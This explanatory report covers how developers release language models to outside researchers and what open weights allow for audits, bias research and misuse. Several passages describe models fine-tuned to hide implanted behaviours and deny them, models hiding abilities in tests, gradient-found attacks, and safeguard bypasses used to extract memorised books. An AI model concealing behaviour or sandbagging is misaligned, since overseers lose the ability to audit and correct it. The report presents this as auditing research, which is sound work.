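# Responsible release of large language models to outside researchers: staged access, licences, community review and the case for sharing weights

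## What does it mean to release a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Releasing one means giving people outside the organisation that built it some way to use or examine it. A release can range from a paper describing the model to a set of files that anyone can download, run and alter. Developers have argued since 2019 about how far to go. Their decisions matter to outside researchers in universities, civil society, government and other companies who want to check a model for bias, security flaws or dangerous abilities. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so few of these researchers could build a comparable model themselves, and they depend on developers to share models for study.

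### The parts of a model

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. The program turns input text into numbers, combines those with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Anyone who has the weights and the fairly small amount of code needed to run them has the model. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are used at each step, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

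Pre-training produces the weights. The program predicts each next fragment of a very large body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. The resulting pre-trained model can continue almost any text but isn't specialised for a particular task. The developer then fine-tunes it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, which might show it how to answer questions, draft legal documents or refuse a request for help with a weapon. Anyone else who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, using examples of their own choosing.

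Developers also add safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with harmful acts. Some are in the weights, because fine-tuning has taught the model to refuse certain requests. Others run separately on the developer's computers, including filters that screen requests and answers, and monitoring that flags suspicious accounts. Someone who receives a copy of the weights gets the trained refusals, which further training can remove, but not the filters or monitoring.

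With access through an application programming interface (API), the model stays on the developer's computers. A researcher's program sends text over the internet, and those computers run the model and send back an answer. The developer can see every request, limit how many a user makes, refuse some of them and close an account. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, but the altered weights stay on the developer's computers.

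### What, to whom, when and how

In May 2022, developers' release policies differed widely. EleutherAI, Meta and the BigScience project favoured broadly open release. OpenAI offered the public an API, Microsoft offered one to selected academics, and Google and DeepMind published only papers about their largest models. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues surveyed these policies in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* and objected to each developer setting its own policy alone. They proposed a review board to advise on researchers' requests for access and split the release decision into four questions. They used "release" to mean only access for outside researchers, not product launches.

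A release can include more than weights. Liang and colleagues distinguish direct assets, which let people use an existing model, from indirect assets, which let people understand how a model came about or build a new one.

Direct assets give researchers one of three levels of access to a model. At the lowest level, the developer runs tests on the researcher's behalf. This gives the developer tight oversight and saves the cost of maintaining an API, but staff have to handle every request, and researchers can't do work that requires back-and-forth with the model. An API lets researchers query the model themselves, without staff handling each request. Access to the weights is the highest level, and allows work such as inventing new fine-tuning methods. A developer can provide this access without releasing the weights for download by letting researchers work on them inside a computing environment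 it controls.

Indirect assets are the paper, the code for training and preparing data, the training data itself, and the computing power to train again. A detailed enough paper could in principle amount to releasing the model, because a rich organisation could rebuild it from the description, but Liang and colleagues thought that in practice papers leave out too much for that. Researchers need the two kinds of asset for different questions. They can use the weights to measure how a finished model treats two dialects of English, but they need the data, code and computing power to learn whether it would have treated them differently if the developer had left out one source of text.

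The group *to whom* a developer releases a model widens in stages, from colleagues it already trusts, to people who answer a public call and win approval, and then to everyone. Each wider group brings more varied outlooks, but the developer can trust it less. *When* to release the model depends on both its safety results and outside circumstances, such as which other models already exist. Liang and colleagues wanted each expansion of access to wait on conditions, such as a passed safety test and enough time for analysis. *How* to release the model concerns upkeep. Researchers should have a public channel for reporting faults, much as programmers report software bugs, and developers should tell users when they update or retire a model.

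The questions of what to release, to whom, when and how partly depend on one another. If a developer releases the weights to everyone, it decides on timing only once, and recipients can choose whether to follow most of the measures it might use to control how the model is released.

### The gradient of release

A year later, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranged the options on a single scale of six levels, based on releases between 2018 and 2022. The table follows the paper's descriptions of the levels and adds some newer examples.

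| Level | What an outside researcher can do | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read what the developer publishes and comment on the samples it picks | Control everything, since nobody outside can reach the model | DeepMind's Gopher at its announcement |
| Gradual or staged | Whatever the current stage allows, often as a selected partner | Delay or cancel the next stage; monitor, refuse, correct and withdraw as long as the weights stay in-house | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
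| Hosted | Type requests into a website or app and study the answers | Monitor, refuse, correct the model for all users at once, withdraw it | ChatGPT at its launch |
| API | Run large automated tests; sometimes fine-tune | Monitor, limit and refuse requests, correct the model, close accounts, withdraw it | Anthropic's Claude models |
| Downloadable | Run, inspect and alter the weights; keep one fixed version for later checks | Offer a corrected version, delete its own copy, sue over a broken licence; it cannot monitor or refuse use on other people's machines, or recall copies | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro |
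| Fully open | All of that, and also examine the training data and attempt to rebuild the model | The same as for a downloadable model, with no power to choose who gets it | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

The scale is useful, but its levels overlap, because staging is a timetable that a developer can apply at almost any level. For example, OpenAI staged the release of GPT-6 Astra while keeping the weights to itself. It opened the model on 3 September 2026 to business customers in a trusted-access programme and promised API access and a subscriber launch within days, according to *OpenAI发布新款模型GPT-6 Astra*, Wu's (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Solaiman also treats selection of users as a separate choice, since a developer can restrict a download to approved people, though it cannot then see whether they pass the files on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a revised scale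 that drops staging and gives fine-tuning through an API its own level.

A model's place on the scale also doesn't determine who can use it in practice. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability from access. Meta had published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, but running it locally took at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. A research group without that money could rent machines or use a hosting company's API, in which case the host, rather than Meta, could monitor its use. The hardware barrier has since fallen a good deal. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open describes the model, which is twice the size of Llama 3.1 405B, running on two desktop Apple computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each.

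### Why publication cannot be undone

A developer can move a model along the scale from closed to open at any time, but nobody can reverse an open-weight release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore call such releases "one-directional" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

Weights are files, and a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. It can delete its own copy and ask hosting sites such as Hugging Face to do the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a real obstacle for casual users, who may not know where else to look. It does little to stop a determined person, who needs to find only one surviving copy. Public release also makes flaws harder to fix. If a hosted model has a dangerous flaw, the developer can replace the model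 on its own machines, and later requests go to the repaired version. If the weights are public, the developer can publish a repaired set, but people can keep using the old one, including anyone who wants to exploit the flaw.

A closed developer can withdraw a model from all its users. In June 2026, Anthropic abruptly disabled its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all users after a US export control order of 12 June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026). Had the weights been public, Anthropic could have shut down only its own service. A developer can also restore a hosted model after withdrawing it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes Fable 5, with a list price, in a comparison from August.

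*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), following earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues, attributes five properties to open-weight models: broader access, greater freedom to customise, the ability to run and adapt the model locally, the developer's inability to monitor or moderate use, and the developer's inability to recall the model once it is released. Researchers want the first three, but releasing the weights also brings the last two, which worry safety teams.

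The asymmetry gives a developer in doubt a reason to wait, though not a conclusive one, because waiting leaves both options open. But waiting also holds up research, and Liang and colleagues saw open release as the better way to understand risks in the long run. A closed model's weights may also leak. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and publish the weights afterwards, but Solaiman recounts that they leaked 12 days into the hosted phase.

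### Open-weight is not open-source

People often call any downloadable model "open source", though the term usually implies that more has been released than actually has. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into fragments), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to obtain the probabilities the model assigns to any input. The definition does not require the developer to release the training data.

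Anyone may study, change and share open-source software for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, extended the idea to AI in 2024. Its AI definition requires the code and a detailed account of the training data, but not necessarily the data itself. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with such an account. Even that account may not be enough. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) argues that meaningfully studying a model involves understanding its training data or procedures, which weights do not disclose.

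Licences also affect how open a model is. Meta's Llama models came with restrictive conditions and without training code, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not count them as open source. Observers still disagree about individual models. Solaiman placed BLOOM, a multilingual model from more than 1,000 BigScience researchers, at the fully open end of the scale, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it a step lower because its licence forbids some uses. Complete openness is possible. Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

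Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that the weights are what count for risk, because they let people repurpose a model whatever its licence permits and whether or not the data is public.

### Who publishes weights in December 2026

The big American developers mostly do not release the weights of their best models. The research group Epoch AI lists Anthropic's Claude models, the main GPT and Gemini models from OpenAI and Google, and xAI's Grok 4 as available through an API. OpenAI and Google do publish the weights of less capable models. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, and Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026. Meta offered Muse Spark only through an API in April 2026, then returned to open weights in August and promised more, as BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight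 push* (2026) reported. Muse Spark Open followed in October, under a licence with limited commercial terms. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta is keeping its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. Amazon published the weights of a large model, Ergo, on 1 December.

Chinese developers supply most of the strongest open-weight models. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI have published the weights of flagship models, while Alibaba publishes some of its Qwen models and sells others only as a service.

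*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the most recent measure of the gap. It takes an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and looks back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached 337 about 93 days earlier. For Ergo, the best American open-weight model, the lag was 177 days.

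Other measures give different estimates. Epoch AI's own index put open-weight models' average lag at four months over the first part of 2026, up from its October 2025 estimate of three months. *How far behind are open models?*, a May 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten on tests with private questions. This difference may arise because open-weight models are tuned more closely to the public tests, in which case the shorter estimates understate the lag. All these figures compare only released models, and as Raschka notes, the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not yet released.

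## What can outside researchers learn from weights that an API does not show?

In 2020 OpenAI published a paper about GPT-3 but did not release its weights. That July, volunteers formed EleutherAI on the chat platform Discord to build a similar model that anyone could study. The group released GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B, for a time the world's largest open-source language model, in early 2022. Stella Biderman, later EleutherAI's executive director, told the US Senate that the founders thought OpenAI's decision to withhold the weights was holding back research on the capabilities, limitations and biases of such models.

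EleutherAI's *why release a large language model* argues for release mainly on scientific grounds. Some safety research, especially interpretability (the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour), needs the model itself, and some abilities worth studying appear only in models too large for most researchers to train. The post also argues that OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed how simple such a model was to build, and that withholding models would not protect public debate because troll farms were already cheap and easy to run. The scientific argument does not depend on these claims about harm.

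EleutherAI was confident that another model the size of GPT-3 would not cause a catastrophe, because GPT-3 already existed and had not caused one. The group would not have released a model with a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what such a model might do. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *How to Promote Responsible Open Foundation Models* (2023), Biderman said that at least some developers had to be radically transparent, because researchers could not otherwise answer several pressing policy questions.

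### What the weights make possible

The simplest gain from having the weights is seeing the probability the model gives to every possible next word, whereas a chat service returns only text. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* gives the example of a camper who forgets a pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. A researcher testing whether the model's predictions reflect what is physically possible can compare the probability of "leaves" with that of "water", even if the model's first choice would be neither. Asking the model which word is likelier is a different test, because its answer need not match those probabilities. Some APIs return probabilities for the words in an answer, but the paper reports no known closed model at the time of writing that gives them for words the researcher chooses.

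Weights also give access to activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes a text. Researchers can record them to see whether the model represents, say, a job applicant's sex. They can then change those numbers partway through the computation to test whether the information affects the model's decision. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) defines implicit bias as bias that a model encodes internally but does not express directly in its outputs on natural tasks, so an ordinary audit by questionnaire would miss it.

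A gradient shows how a model's output would change with a small change to each weight or each number in the input. Developers use gradients to train models, and testers can use them to search for inputs that make a model fail. Without gradients, testers have to try many inputs and watch the results, which is usually slower. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that several of the most effective attacks on closed models came from running a gradient-based search on an open model and trying the result on the closed one.

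Researchers can use fine-tuning as a controlled experiment by training copies of one model on different examples and comparing them. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found that training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. Such experiments don't always require the weights. For *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the same insecure code. They found that training on number sequences written by the altered model could also cause misbehaviour, even after they removed numbers with sinister associations. With a closed model, though, the developer decides whether to offer fine-tuning, and researchers can't examine the model's internals to see what the training changed.

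Researchers can find out when an ability or a bias appeared by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that a developer saves during training. The finished weights don't contain this history, so the developer has to release the checkpoints as well. EleutherAI, the Allen Institute and Hugging Face released checkpoints, training data and code for their Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM models, respectively.

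### Repeating a result after the service has changed

A researcher who uses a commercial service may not be able to repeat an experiment a few months later. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* cites a test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on recognising prime numbers, in which scores differed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of the same model. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can rerun the test on them.

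Developers also add hidden instructions, filters, web search and other tools to the model behind an API, and can change any of them without notice. If the answers change, an outside researcher can't tell whether the developer altered the model or one of these additions. Someone with the weights can keep a fixed copy and run it without the additions. Results can still vary with the processor, the software version and any compression of the weights, so researchers need to report these details.

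For this reason, *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* puts replicability ahead of benchmark scores as a guide to choosing a model, and advises social scientists to start with small, open models. Researchers can run these on a laptop or a university cluster, which also keeps interview transcripts and other sensitive data off a company's servers.

Closed models are still good enough for some research. One success shows that a system can do a task, and others can check a mathematical proof without access to the model that produced it. Some research requires a closed model, such as studies of how people use ChatGPT.

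### Memorised books and biased hiring

Copyright lawsuits have made it important to know how much of a particular book a model has memorised. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured this for 200 books and 14 models. They cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens (words or word fragments), gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

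p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

A model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would reproduce the whole passage only about 0.5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if the model's chance of reproducing it in full was at least 0.1%, which corresponds to an average of about 87% per token.

A researcher with the weights can calculate the probability that the model will reproduce a passage exactly by running it once on that passage. With an API that returns only text, a researcher would need about a thousand requests to expect one exact match at the 0.1% threshold. *The Great Gatsby* yields roughly 27,000 passages, so testing it this way would take about 27 million requests.

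Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*. This creates a problem for companies that say models store only statistical patterns. It also creates one for authors who want to sue as a single class, because the amount memorised varies so much from book to book.

Researchers can often detect hiring bias in a model through an API, but explaining or correcting it takes more than API access. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen CVs that differed only in signals of race or sex. The models showed little bias in simple tests that included an instruction to avoid it. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept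 only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. Both open models and closed ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, favoured Black over white applicants and women over men.

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the bias inside the open models. They averaged the activations for each of two groups, such as men and women, and took the difference between the averages as a direction in the model's internal space. Whenever the model processed a CV, they shifted its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the groups, which removed a simple signal of the applicant's sex. They did the same for race. The gaps fell below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral-24B and by 1% to 3.7% for Gemma-3. The directions came from artificial examples but also worked on real CVs, which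 suggests that they are fairly general.

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) asked where models' hiring biases come from. They tested 29 models on invented candidates for 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. Fine-tuned models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than candidates without a disability.

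Wang and colleagues compared ten pre-trained models with their fine-tuned versions to isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. These percentages are large partly because the effects started small. The underlying figures imply that the advantage for women grew from about 2.6% to 13.5%, and the penalty for disabled candidates from about 3.4% to 8.4%. A commercial API normally offers only the fine-tuned version, so it would not allow this comparison.

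They also looked inside Olmo-3, the only model family in the study with fully open training data. In the final layer of its 32-billion-weight model, fine-tuning had shifted the internal representations of race and gender in favour of Black and female candidates, but had shifted the representation of disability against disabled candidates. The safety portion of the fine-tuning data mentioned disability nearly as often as race, but examples supporting equal standing for disabled people were 40% less common than those supporting racial equality. This may well explain the shift. Confirming it would require rebalancing the examples and training the model again, which is possible with Olmo-3 because its data is public.

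### Is an API enough for an audit?

By early 2024, outside auditors of leading closed models had mostly worked with black-box access, which let them send inputs and see outputs. Casper and colleagues argued that this was too little for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny share of all possible inputs and has to guess where the failures are. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors also can't test the model separately from its filters, and the reasons a language model gives for its decisions are often not the real ones.

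The main example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to suit a user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can compare answers to conservative and liberal users, but matching answers show only that those questions revealed no difference. With white-box access, which includes the weights and activations, the auditor can train a simple program to guess the user's politics from the activations. If the program fails, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics, which is much stronger evidence than matching answers. If the program succeeds, the result shows less, since a model might represent a user's politics and never act on them.

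*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives more weight to the strengths of black-box tests, arguing that they work on any kind of model and show how the system would behave in practice. It therefore treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide the best experimental evidence that an API may be enough, in *AuditBench*. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constantly flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained the copies not to admit it. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to teach concealment, which produced 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final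 guesses was right.

Using ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Its three best tools, all black-box, used a second model to write many varied prompts and raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools that read or altered activations did worse. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger concealment training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

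This result counts against the claim that auditors always do better with the weights, but the test has limits. The agent often used its tools badly. In one case the activations pointed to competitive programming, which was close to the hidden behaviour, but the agent still asked generic questions about code. A skilled person might have followed the clue. All the main results also come from one base model with artificially implanted behaviours. Implanting them probably helped the white-box tools, though, because narrow fine-tuning tends to leave clear traces in the activations.

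The three best tools also need unusual control over the model's input. In one, the model continues raw text without a chat format, and in another, the researcher writes the opening words of the model's answer. A commercial API may not allow either. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models hiding their abilities in tests.

Casper and colleagues also describe access that lets an auditor run any computation on the weights without being able to copy them, so their argument doesn't imply that developers should publish weights. An auditor with this access can still compute gradients, read activations and fine-tune the model. They suggested providing it through research APIs or secure rooms on the developer's premises, though they considered designing an API that is both flexible and secure an unsolved problem. In a single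 audit, an auditor could learn nearly as much this way as by downloading the weights. But the developer can still end the access, and other researchers may be unable to repeat the work.

### Could developers do this research themselves?

Developers can study their own weights, and they have the training data, the computing power and the staff who built the model. Much important interpretability work comes from inside these companies. But outsiders have to take the results on trust. Casper and colleagues noted that developers ran most evaluations of closed models themselves and chose which methods and results to disclose. Tse and colleagues say one of the main benefits of open weights is that outsiders can check developers' claims about capability and safety.

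Company researchers also use open models when they want others to build on their work. Samuel Marks of Anthropic co-wrote the 2025 hiring study and *AuditBench*. The experiments on model internals in those papers used Gemma, Mistral and Llama models, and the *AuditBench* team published its 56 altered models for others to test. Had it used a closed Claude model, the team could have shared only its results.

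Outsiders may also ask questions that a developer would not have prioritised. Wang and colleagues, who work at University College London and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, note that AI fairness researchers have studied disability less than race or gender. Their disability result is also the one least favourable to current fine-tuning methods.

### Do findings on open models hold for closed ones?

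Many of the most widely used models are closed, so research on open weights is more useful if its findings also apply to closed models. The evidence on whether they do is mixed and depends on what the researchers measured.

Some commercial models have also memorised books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such models, mainly on books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word, without the researchers bypassing any safeguards. GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0%, and only after they bypassed its safeguards. For most of the books they tried, they recovered 10% or less. They knew which books to try from the work on open models, but could not have predicted from it how much each closed model would reproduce.

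Karvonen and Marks found hiring gaps in the same direction in open and closed models, and Wang and colleagues found their pattern in proprietary systems too. However, researchers have confirmed only the outcome in closed models, since nobody outside the companies can check whether fine-tuning shifts these models' activations as it does those of Olmo-3.

Open models differ most from closed ones in how they refuse unsafe requests. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave three open-weight and three closed models 11 tasks in which an innocent instruction would cause harm, such as putting a knife away when the only free surface is a child's toy box. Over 11,480 trials, it compared what the models said in chat with what they did when controlling a simulated robot arm. The open-weight models were unsafe 65 percentage points more often with the arm than in chat. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, was about as safe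 as the GPT models in chat, with unsafe answers in 2% of trials, but acted unsafely in 80% with the arm. The closed models' unsafe rate did not measurably rise, so a researcher who had studied only open models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about closed ones.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 72 models and found a median safety violation rate of 72.8% for open-weight models and 23.7% for proprietary ones. Model size and release date may explain part of this difference, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old proprietary model, had a rate of 93.3%.

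One likely reason for the difference is that memorisation comes from pre-training, which developers do in broadly similar ways, while refusals depend on each company's own fine-tuning and filters. Alt counted answers blocked by a provider's filter as refusals, so some of the closed models' advantage may come from software outside the weights, which researchers can't measure by studying open weights.

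A separate doubt is whether findings carry over to the leading models, since many researchers study far smaller ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) argues that people are too pessimistic about this. Small models are much more sensitive to training settings, but once researchers tune these carefully, regularities seen in large models appear in small ones as well. The paper gives less reason for optimism about research on training data, where small experiments are still poor predictors of what happens at scale.

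Finally, open-weight models lag behind the leading closed models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts the gap at 6 to 12 months, based on research from 2024 and 2025, while Raschka's December 2026 comparison put it at about three months for the best open-weight model. If a worrying behaviour first appears in a leading closed model, outside researchers may have to wait that long before they can examine the weights of a comparable model.

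### What it costs to use released weights

To run a released model, a research group first needs enough memory to hold the weights. The amount is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. OPT-175B, which Meta shared with approved researchers in 2022, has 175 billion weights. At 2 bytes each, they fill 350 gigabytes (GB), so the group needs at least five specialised processors with 80 GB of memory each. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 1 byte each, fills 1,000 GB and needs at least thirteen of these processors.

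| Model | Bytes per weight | Memory for the weights | 80 GB processors needed | Cost at $25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion weights (the larger Olmo-3) | 2 | 64 GB | 1 | $25,000 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3 70B) | 2 | 140 GB | 2 | $50,000 |
| 175 billion | 2 | 350 GB | 5 | $125,000 |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 GB | 13 | $325,000 |

The price is the one that Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 405B, and it leaves out servers, electricity and staff. The processor counts are also minimums, because the processors need spare memory for activations and the text in progress. Models such as Muse Spark Open use only some of their weights at each step but still have to store all of them.

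Fine-tuning takes far more memory. The usual method stores a gradient and several other numbers for every weight, for a total of about 16 bytes per weight. A 175-billion-weight model would need 2,800 GB, which requires at least 35 processors. Most groups would save memory by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones, as Sheshadri and colleagues did for *AuditBench*.

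A university group with one server of eight such processors has 640 GB of memory. It can run the 175-billion-weight model and do interpretability research on anything smaller, including the Gemma, Mistral, Llama and Olmo models in the studies above. For the trillion-weight model, it would need a second server or could compress the weights to half a byte each, reducing them to 500 GB. Compression can change a model's behaviour, so the group would be studying a slightly different model from the one the developer released.

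Groups without a server can use shared facilities. The US National Deep Inference Fabric, funded by the National Science Foundation, and its European counterpart eDIF run widely used open-weight models on their own machines. Researchers can read the models' internal states there for free, and the NNsight software package lets them alter those states without writing all the code themselves. Commercial hosts such as Hugging Face's inference service charge for use but can return token probabilities, which are enough for many evaluations. If one of these services drops a model, another can load the same weights so that researchers can continue their work.

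## What harm can follow once weights are public?

Public weights are useful to criminals for the same reasons they are useful to outside researchers. Both can alter the model, run it in private and keep a copy that nobody can take back. The case for restriction is therefore strongest for abilities that could do serious damage if misused. Much of the argument in 2026 has been about the ability to break into computer systems, because open-weight models have become much better at it and attackers have begun to use them.

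### What the developer can no longer do

If someone uses a hosted model to prepare a break-in at a hospital, the developer may notice and close the account. The developer can't see what the same person does with a downloaded copy. The refusals trained into the weights still apply at first, but people can remove them, often easily.

How much anyone else can monitor the use of a downloaded model depends on where it runs. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, distinguish between a person's own computer, general-purpose rented machines, and companies that specialise in hosting models. The specialist hosts know which models their customers use, so a developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with them. This would catch careless users, but someone who wants to avoid detection can run the model elsewhere.

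Unintended faults also persist once weights are public. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's flagship model, repeatedly ignored instructions in tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Z.ai could correct this in its own service, but not in copies already downloaded.

Developers of closed models also have imperfect control over misuse. People who defend a program routinely search it for security flaws, so a developer that sees a request to do this may not be able to tell whether it is misuse. Safeguards on APIs also fail. A fair assessment therefore compares open weights with this imperfect control.

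### Measuring what a release adds

Kapoor and colleagues built a framework around this kind of comparison. They noted that an open model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet. A test showing that the model answers such questions therefore doesn't show that releasing it made anyone less safe. What matters is the marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

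How much harm a release adds depends on what it is compared with. An assessor could compare an open-weight model with web search, with a closed model behind an API, or with the open-weight models people already have. EleutherAI used GPT-3, a closed model, as its baseline when it argued that another model of that size would not cause a catastrophe. Comparing a new model with existing ones is reasonable for one release but can mislead over a series. If each developer compares its model only with the previous one, every step can look small while the total risk grows a great deal.

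Kapoor and colleagues worked through the framework's six steps for automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software.

| Step | What the assessor has to establish | Their answer in February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Lone hackers, small groups or state-backed teams use a model to find flaws |
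| Existing risk | How much of this harm occurs without open models | Attackers already have automated tools, and need one working flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them |
| Existing defences | What limits the harm now | Layers of security, defenders' own scanning, and payments to people who report flaws |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add | No known case of malicious users succeeding this way with an open model |
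| Ease of defence | Whether defenders can adapt to the added risk | They can run the same models on their own code, and they know their own systems better |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What has to stay true for the answer to hold | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and more capable models do not greatly shift the balance |

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without consent, because open image models had already caused clear harm and defending against it seemed hard. They also warned that writers on "cybersecurity risk" often lump together threats that need separate analyses, such as finding flaws and writing malware.

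Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the analyses incomplete. They concluded that none of these six studies was enough on its own to show that open models had increased the risk, though they did not take this to mean that the studies were wrong.

The framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't compare the added risk with the benefits or include what society loses if the developer keeps the weights private. It also covers only known kinds of harm. Its conclusion about cybersecurity was explicitly tied to the models and defences of early 2024, and both have changed a great deal.

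### How far open models trail in cyberattacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months.

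One of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. A data analyst with little security knowledge could usually solve the easiest tasks, while eight typically call for ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched two closed models from four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

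The other kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The main range has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer ranges. A model may also stall because it is poor at long plans in general, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

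The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result in its own assessment of GLM-5.2, completed on 8 July. It rated the model's cyber capabilities level with those of Opus 4.6, and its overall capabilities level with those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. By this measure, the open model was about four months behind in cyber capabilities and about six months behind overall.

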